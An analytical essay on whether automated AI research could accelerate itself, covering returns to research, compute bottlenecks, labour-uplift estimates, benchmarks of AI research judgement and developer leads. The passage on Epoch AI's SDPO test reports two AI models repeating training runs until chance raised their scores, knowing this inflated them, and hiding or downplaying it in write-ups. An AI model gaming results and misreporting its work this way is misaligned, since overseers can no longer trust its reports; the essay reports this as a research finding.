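In farming and chip-making, progress has stayed steady only because the research effort kept growing. AI could supply that growth by itself. Suppose that AI does all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the research needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

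The table shows three rounds, each of which doubles efficiency. It assumes the first round takes a year and gives the number of researchers and the amount of research needed as multiples of their first-round levels.

| Round | AI researchers | Research needed, r = 0.5 | Time, r = 0.5 | Research needed, r = 2 | Time, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 months | 1.4 | 8.5 months |
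| 3 | 4 | 16 | 48 months | 2 | 6 months |

If r is exactly 1, the work grows as fast as the workforce, so every round takes a year. Cunningham and colleagues call progress "self-sustaining acceleration" when it speeds up without more staff or chips from outside the loop.

If r stayed at 2 forever, the rounds would shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 41 months. No real process does this, so something has to slow the rounds down. The fifth round would last only three months, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run today can take that long or longer. A developer might get around this limit by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

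The value of r also affects how much of an efficiency advantage a head start gives. If one of two identical developers stays a year behind the other, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's when the leader finishes its first round. A year later, with r at 2, it is about three times as efficient, because the leader is already in its third round when the follower finishes its first. With r at 0.5, the ratio has fallen to about 1.6.

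### Estimates of r

If research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year. They assume that research input, counting both people and chips, triples each year. Both growth rates are then ln 3 per year, so r is 1, which is the dividing line.

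Chan and colleagues cite higher figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after AI took over all the research, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

The data behind these figures are weak. Other estimates of the annual efficiency gain listed by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for all improvements combined. If research input still triples each year, r is about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, so the choice of estimate can determine whether the model predicts that gains fade or accelerate. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.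 It also suspects that most of the progress came from better data rather than new algorithms.

Research input is hard to measure too. Public headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. This division is also changing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input has been growing faster than threefold a year and efficiency growth has not sped up to match, r is lower than these estimates.

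### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI does not yet do all the research, so doubling efficiency does not yet double the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how much research input a developer gains from each improvement in its models. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if research input doubles over those 4.5 points, which is roughly 15% per point.

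The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering work at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. A gain of about 9% per point compounds to fourfold over 16 points. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research input by only about half.

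Even 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their uplift. The factor of 4 also covers only labour. By Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, four times the labour gives 2.1 times the research input, or about 5% a point. However, the 15% threshold applies only if r is 1. If r were 2.1, the threshold would be about 7% a point, which 9% would meet but 5% would not.

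The gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are likely getting close. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the calibration called it "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

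An acceleration could also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI may be good at improving only some parts of model training, and some of those may have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can run at most twice as fast on that chip. The speed-ups from AI-written code for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip may be this kind of gain. Once AI has made the easy parts more efficient, most of the resources go to the parts it cannot improve, so the acceleration stops.

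They also consider a case in which only a narrow set of abilities improves faster. A model might rapidly get better at work with checkable answers, including improving algorithms, without getting much better at the messier work that most customers need. Its developer could then widen its lead in AI research while its products improved at about the usual pace.

### More AI researchers with the same chips

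AI models that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. How much a shortage of chips matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. The higher σ is, the more researchers can make up for the shortage by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. When σ is low, they have more ideas than they can test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs like this:

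research input = [γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes compute^γ × labour^(1 − γ), which has the same form as Greenblatt's. If the weights are equal and the developer has no more chips than before, extra labour multiplies research input as follows:

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
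|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Without limit | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If σ is 0.5, research can at most double in speed, however many AI researchers the developer runs. This limit is like the one in Amdahl's law, except that the bottleneck is experiments rather than human work.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for runaway progress. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, research input stays under its ceiling, so more AI labour alone can cause runaway progress only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

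When σ is exactly 1, compute slows the loop but doesn't cap it, and gains feed on themselves only if r exceeds 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45, that threshold is about 1.8. A developer with an r of 1.2, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range, would see its gains fade even if AI did all its research.

### Two estimates of σ

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should use far more compute per employee as this happens. They gathered 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

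They first measured research compute by the number of calculations it could perform and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute easily substitute for each other. They then measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing research compute by the compute used for training, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

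The answers differ because training runs grew so much. Suppose a company's research compute and its main training run both grow tenfold. The company can run ten times as many experiments as before if small ones are still informative, but only as many as before if each experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the main run. Better algorithms do not change this, because they make the experiments and the main run more effective in the same proportion.

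The price per calculation fell, and companies ran many more calculations per employee, as they would if compute could replace staff. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without those experiments.

Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, even though the second estimate is meant to measure that number's effect. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

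The ratio may not be right for OpenAI either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The estimates of σ would not be affected if the ratio were off by the same amount throughout the data, but they would be if the true ratio changed gradually over the decade.

The higher estimate uses somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. Neither estimate is reliable enough to use in a forecast. Still, their disagreement shows that the case for a compute bottleneck depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

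### Whether small experiments are enough

Some improvements hardly show up in small experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers mainly tested it on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Its benefits became clear only as models grew. A developer that relied on small tests could have dropped it.

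Such methods may account for much of the field's progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an appendix, they describe an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. A developer at that limit could not improve its models further without more training compute, however good its research.

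Other results do carry over from small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these predictions. If an experiment needs only a thousandth of the compute of the main run, a developer can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one main run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such a fixed advantage does not remove the ceiling, because the number of experiments still stops growing. To keep raising the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

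Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed" and ask for more data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a fairly easy way to get some, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, σ is probably low.

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

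Cotra judges the strength of the feedback loop differently, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and working backwards to the labour uplift that AI must be providing.

Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that larger training runs account for about a third of AI progress and better methods for two thirds. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes 1/3 of the old pace of progress. Doubling that pace then requires better methods to contribute 5/3 instead of 2/3, so compute multipliers have to grow 2.5 times as fast. With an even split, they would have to grow 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

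She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so that progress on multipliers is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If research compute follows its previous trend, labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up, or between 4 and 9. Finally, she allows for diminishing returns. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so they need an even larger uplift to maintain the new pace. She puts the labour uplift at roughly 10, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, though she stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

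The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. With Greenblatt's 0.55, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3 before any allowance for diminishing returns, and an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast. He also finds exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and with those, doubling overall progress would take uplifts of 3.7 and 21 respectively.

The result depends equally on the starting figure. If Anthropic's acceleration was only 1.4, METR's lower estimate, and AI caused all of it, Cotra's method would need multipliers to grow 1.6 times as fast and labour uplift to be about 2.6. That uplift is almost the same as Kwa's estimate from the amount of code. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because of large-scale reasoning training, the acceleration is little evidence of how large labour uplift was.

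Cotra reasons that better models would increase the uplift, and a larger uplift would produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Forecasters were much more cautious in August 2025, when METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely growth in effective compute was to triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

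Cotra's extrapolation assumes that METR is right about the doubling and its cause, that labour uplift will rise fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that research compute will not become the limit. The second assumption is demanding because, by her own reasoning, uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the third assumption, at least in the short term.

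Compute may not be a bottleneck, because Anthropic can obtain more chips. If so, some of the acceleration that Cotra attributes to labour may have come from compute.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli makes this argument, using Greenblatt's formula. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas worth testing, the chips that test them become more valuable, and the company has a strong incentive to use more of them. If AI multiplies labour by K, and compute costs the same however much the company uses, its best response is to multiply research compute by K as well. Research then speeds up by:

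K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Going by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If that figure includes the effect of the added compute, AI's direct share of the acceleration is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and research compute's share is 36%. METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not contradict Tadepalli's argument, which is about research compute.

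His argument also changes the result of Cotra's calculation. Compute multipliers still have to grow about 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. But if research compute rises in proportion to labour, a labour uplift of 2.5 is enough, before accounting for diminishing returns. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and METR's doubling could therefore both be right if Anthropic's research compute had risen to about 2.5 times the level implied by its earlier trend.

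The assumption about cost is the weak point. A company can buy or rent more chips, or take them from training and from customers, but it will usually start with the cheapest option, so each further chip may cost more than the last. If it does, the company adds less compute than it would at a constant cost, and AI's direct share of the gain is larger. Greenblatt's formula can give the size of this difference for a company that adds compute until the next chip would cost more than it is worth, assuming the value of each unit of research progress stays constant.

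| Cost of the next chip when research compute doubles | Research compute after a fourfold labour uplift | AI's direct share of the combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 times | 55% |
| 1.4 times as high | 2.1 times | 70% |
| 2 times as high | 1.6 times | 78% |
| 2.4 times as high | 1.5 times | 80% |
| No more chips at any price | No increase | 100% |

AI would account directly for 80% of the combined gain only if the cost of the next chip more than doubled with every doubling of research compute. That increase seems steep for a single developer. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so one company could outbid other users without waiting for new factories. Developers can also move chips between projects quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra in August.

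But the easy ways to get more compute for experiments are limited. If experiments already use most of a company's R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the company has little training compute left to shift to them. The AI agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. And if every developer has better agents and wants more compute at the same time, they bid against one another. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the production of compute would require dramatic economic changes.

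It is therefore reasonable to expect the cost of the next chip to rise, though less steeply than it would have to if METR's 80% were AI's direct share. If that cost rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2 with each doubling, AI directly accounts for 70% to 78% of the combined gain, or about 56% to 62% of Anthropic's whole acceleration. That is more than Tadepalli's figure but well below 80%.

METR could reasonably credit AI with the effect of the extra compute too, since the company would have had less reason to add it without AI. Data on research compute over time would show how much was added. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing power, but it has released only one snapshot, which cannot show whether research compute grew faster than before.

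### The model and the chips together

If research needs both labour and compute, a withheld model helps a developer most when the developer can also expand its experiments. Suppose one company gets a labour uplift of 4 from its withheld model, while a rival gets 2.5 from a public model. If both have the same research compute, the first company's research is about 30% faster under Greenblatt's formula. The rival can cancel that advantage by using 1.8 times as much research compute as the first company.

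A company with few chips, such as MiniMax or Zhipu AI, would find it much harder to keep up with the leader. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute would need 6.6 times the leader's research labour to keep pace. Even a stolen copy of the leader's model would at best give the company the same uplift per researcher as the leader gets.

It would also have fewer chips to run the model on. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs similar to today's. A developer with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many.

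Chips matter even more if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on the two, a tenfold increase in labour alone makes research 1.8 times as fast, while a tenfold increase in both makes it ten times as fast. Two companies with the same stock of chips would then stay fairly close even if one had a much better model.

Withholding a model can make it harder to pay for those chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which the company spends on more compute. A developer that keeps its best model off the market weakens this loop, although AI companies have so far funded their spending more from outside investors than from revenue.

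## How well AI chooses and judges research

Research judgement is skill at choosing problems and experiments and deciding which results to trust. A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, so *TastyBench*, a project to measure this skill in language models, treats it as a form of compute efficiency. By Greenblatt's formula, learning as much from half as many experiments would make research about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45).

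By Amdahl's law, the time people spend on judgement also limits how much automation can speed up research. If a person needs two days to choose a problem and three to check the result, they can finish at most one project per working week, however fast an agent runs the experiments. Anthropic says people are still better, "for now", at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. At OpenAI, people also set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

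### Tests with a fixed goal

AI does best when people have already chosen the goal and a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

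The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic cannot train its real models 52 times as fast. Comparing the models with each other and with the person is more informative, since they all start from the same code.

In a harder test, published in April 2026, Anthropic also let Claude choose the experiments. The problem was how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week, and a team of agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

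The agents worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Someone still had to find out whether the method was useful outside the test, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that matter for a developer's lead.

### Choosing the next experiment

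*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. The tested model describes an experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The tested model then decides what to try next. There are eight tasks, including selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

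If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach a given result much faster, which frees chips for other experiments. But the trend in the quality of final results may be a better guide to how much these models can improve the next one.

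More thinking may also reduce the chip time that research needs. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval includes no gain, but if the gain is real, it is an example of research labour substituting for research compute.

Opus 5.5 beat the experts even though models were worse than people at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Failing to check probably does little harm on TasteVal, whose tasks were designed to have reliable scores, and more harm in research where results are noisy.

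Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. The test shows little about whether people are better at inventing methods, since 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to try.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on a wider range of work. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeeded about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of task they could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months.

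METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

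### Finding a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

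Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. By a more generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier work.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab using these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

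The comparison sets a high bar for the models in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and the test excludes human projects that failed over the same period. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched SDPO either.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They asked agents to write their own papers on the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for chips. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

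The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They erred by testing these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropping them after weak negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

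Criticism didn't help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive. The reviews therefore don't show that AI can already recognise good research and only has to learn to act on that judgement.

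Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They still tested only two research questions. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

A much larger comparison, *IdeaTaste* (2026), found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents. The agents were better at finding the directions human researchers were working on than at developing them into the concrete approaches those researchers went on to pursue. Expanding the pool of proposals by up to 17 times still left it well below the human level, so a developer could not close the gap just by running more agents. However, *IdeaTaste* measures agreement with human choices, so a good idea that people had overlooked would not count.

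### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with that of its own researchers more directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%.

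Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, almost any sensible alternative had an advantage. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This indicates that the judge did not just prefer answers from AI. It also means that the 64% does not prove Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers.

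How the model would do overall depends on how often researchers go wrong. If f is the share of moments when they do, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, then:

overall win rate = 0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

If researchers go wrong half the time, the model wins 42% of the comparisons. It reaches 50% only if they go wrong about 68% of the time, which seems high for experienced staff, even on difficult problems.

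The test also lacks a human comparison. Suppose the researcher and an equally good colleague each choose well half the time, independently of each other, and the judge splits ties evenly. The colleague would win 75% of the comparisons when the researcher had chosen badly and 25% when the researcher had chosen well. A colleague who chose well only a third of the time would win 67% and 17%, which is close to Claude's results. In this crude model, someone much worse at choosing than the researcher could still win most of the comparisons where the researcher had chosen badly.

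The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. But nobody carried out the steps the models proposed, so the judge had to guess where those steps would have led. Researchers also don't know when they are about to go wrong. To benefit from Claude's suggestions, they have to recognise the good ones, which takes judgement.

Experts often disagree about what good research judgement is. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time at its highest effort. The team confirmed in a discussion of *TASTE* that the human raters agreed more often than chance only after discussing and revising their scores. The models could not do that, although the team argues that letting them reason for longer is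 a fairer way to help them. Part of the gap between the researchers and the model may therefore come from the discussion rather than from better judgement.

### Why the results differ

Whether the AI can see a score explains some of the difference between these results. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, both drops could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. But a visible score is not enough for AI to do well, since the agents in Epoch AI's test had a clear measure to improve and still did badly.

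The length of the project matters less than it may seem, because TasteVal allows up to 120 hours per attempt, the same as the original deadline Kirgis and colleagues set for their paper-writing agents. But scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, so a model soon learns whether its last decision was good. The paper-writing agents could spend days on a poor approach before anything forced them to reconsider.

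Earlier exposure to the method helps, but it was not enough in Epoch AI's test. GPT-6 Astra, which was probably trained on the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results.

Many of these failures involve reading too much into weak evidence. Sol and Fable 5 presented lucky runs as improvements, while the paper-writing agents took a few small failures as proof that an idea was wrong. A developer can reduce such mistakes by requiring agents to repeat their experiments, but this uses more chips and does not help them choose which idea to test.

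The age of the models also explains some of the disagreement. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of only 0.84 on TasteVal, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5. A newer model would probably write better papers, but newer models have also fallen short of a professional standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

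### Small improvements and large ideas

Anthropic acknowledges the objection that the work humans still do may matter most. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare, and that Claude is already good at the incremental work that produces most progress.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, has examples of both kinds of progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts Muon, a training method that people developed in 2024, among the deep contributions. Muon cut the training time by 21%. AI helped with four recent improvements. In a separate project, an AI system made a piece of code used in AlphaFold over 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

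Small improvements can add up to a large one. Ten successive 2.3% cuts in training time would save as much as Muon did. This supports Anthropic's view if the small improvements still work when combined and researchers keep finding more.

Small improvements may run out. Jaffe and Sherburn think that progress on their tasks has come mainly from tuning and adapting known methods, and that it could slow if further gains require new ideas. A large idea can also make more small improvements possible, because researchers can then tune and extend the new method. If so, agents that are good only at small improvements would depend on people to keep supplying large ideas.

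AI can produce deep ideas in some fields, as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows. But mathematicians had already chosen that problem, and they can check a proof step by step. Researchers can't check a new training method that way, and they may learn its value only after a very large training run.

The evidence so far supports Anthropic's view in the short term. METR judged that the company's pace had doubled while people still chose the problems, so AI's weak judgement has evidently not prevented a large acceleration. It is less clear whether this can last for years without better judgement from AI or a steady supply of large ideas from people.

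The kind of progress also affects how well a developer can protect its lead. Rivals reproduced the large idea behind OpenAI's o1 within months, but they would find it much harder to reconstruct hundreds of small improvements inside a private codebase.

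## How much the withheld model adds over what rivals can use

A rival without the withheld model can still use its own models, buy access to the best public one, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run. The advantage of exclusive use is therefore how much faster the developer does research with the withheld model than a rival does with the best substitute. If AI doubles the research speed of both companies, exclusive use adds nothing to the lead.

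No public study measures how much a withheld model adds over what rivals can use. A developer could measure this by giving some of its research teams the withheld model and similar teams the best public one, with equal numbers of chips, and comparing what they discover. Most published figures use other baselines. Anthropic's March poll, for instance, asked researchers to compare Mythos Preview with having no AI.

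The closest evidence comes from test scores. METR's assessment of Anthropic has an appendix on models that the company had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that the newest, "Model 4", finished training in September or October 2026 and scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 174.5. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year, the 4.1-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

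Those points can be roughly converted into research speed. Anthropic's staff poll and Greenblatt's formula together implied that each point on the index adds about 5% to research input, an estimate that is probably too high. Over 4.1 points, that compounds to 22%. The TasteVal trend gives a similar result. If efficiency doubles about every three months, a seven-week head start is equivalent to having about 1.45 times as much experimental compute, which makes research 18% faster by Greenblatt's formula.

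Both calculations are crude, because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's, and skill on TasteVal may not carry over to a company's real research. The length of the head start also matters a lot. By the TasteVal method, a head start of fifteen weeks, the time between wide staff access to Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, would have made research about 40% faster than with the older public models.

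### A two-developer example

An illustrative example shows what a difference of this size does to a lead. Two developers start level. G is the leader's capability lead, in months of progress at the old rate. Each month the leader gains d on its rival, where d is the difference between their research speeds. The rival also copies a share c of whatever lead exists, by any of the routes through which ideas spread. So:

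change in G per month = d − c × G

If the rival works at 1.5 times the old rate and the withheld model makes the leader 20% faster than the rival, the leader works at 1.8 times the old rate, so d is 0.3. Setting c at 5% a month gives the middle column below, and the right-hand column doubles the difference.

| Time since the start | Lead if d = 0.3 | Lead if d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 months | 5.5 months |
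| 2 years | 4.2 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 years | 5.1 months | 10.1 months |
| Long run | 6 months | 12 months |

The lead stops growing because a larger lead gives the rival more to copy. When the lead is six months, the 5% that the rival copies each month is 0.3 months, which equals the leader's monthly gain. If the leader had exclusive use only half the time, it would gain an average of 0.15 months each month, and the lead would settle at around three months.

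Halving c has the same long-run effect as doubling d. A developer can therefore gain as much from keeping its methods secret as from having a much better model, which may be why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report. The 5% used for c is a round number, since nobody has measured it. c is probably higher for large ideas than for small improvements.

So far the example treats d as fixed. If a larger lead gives the leader better research tools, d grows with the lead. Suppose d equals k × G. Then:

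change in G per month = (k − c) × G

The lead compounds only if k exceeds c. If c is 5% and k is 8%, the lead grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. If k is 3% and c is still 5%, the lead shrinks by 2% a month, even though the leader always has the better model.

We can't tell from the available figures which side of the line k is on. At Anthropic's old rate, a month of progress was about 1.25 points on AECI. If each point makes research 5% faster, each month of lead would make it about 6% faster, so k would be 0.06 against a rival working at the old rate. A faster rival would make k larger, because the same percentage advantage is then worth more months of progress. But k would be smaller if the rival can buy the leader's recent models, because the rival's tools are then less far behind than its own research. With k and c both so uncertain, a forecast that the lead will compound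 depends on an assumption about how quickly rivals copy.

A developer's lead measured in time can shrink even if its lead in capability stays the same. A rival that is six months behind at the old rate of progress needs four months to reach the leader's present level if it works 1.5 times as fast, and three months if it works twice as fast.

### How far open-weight models trail

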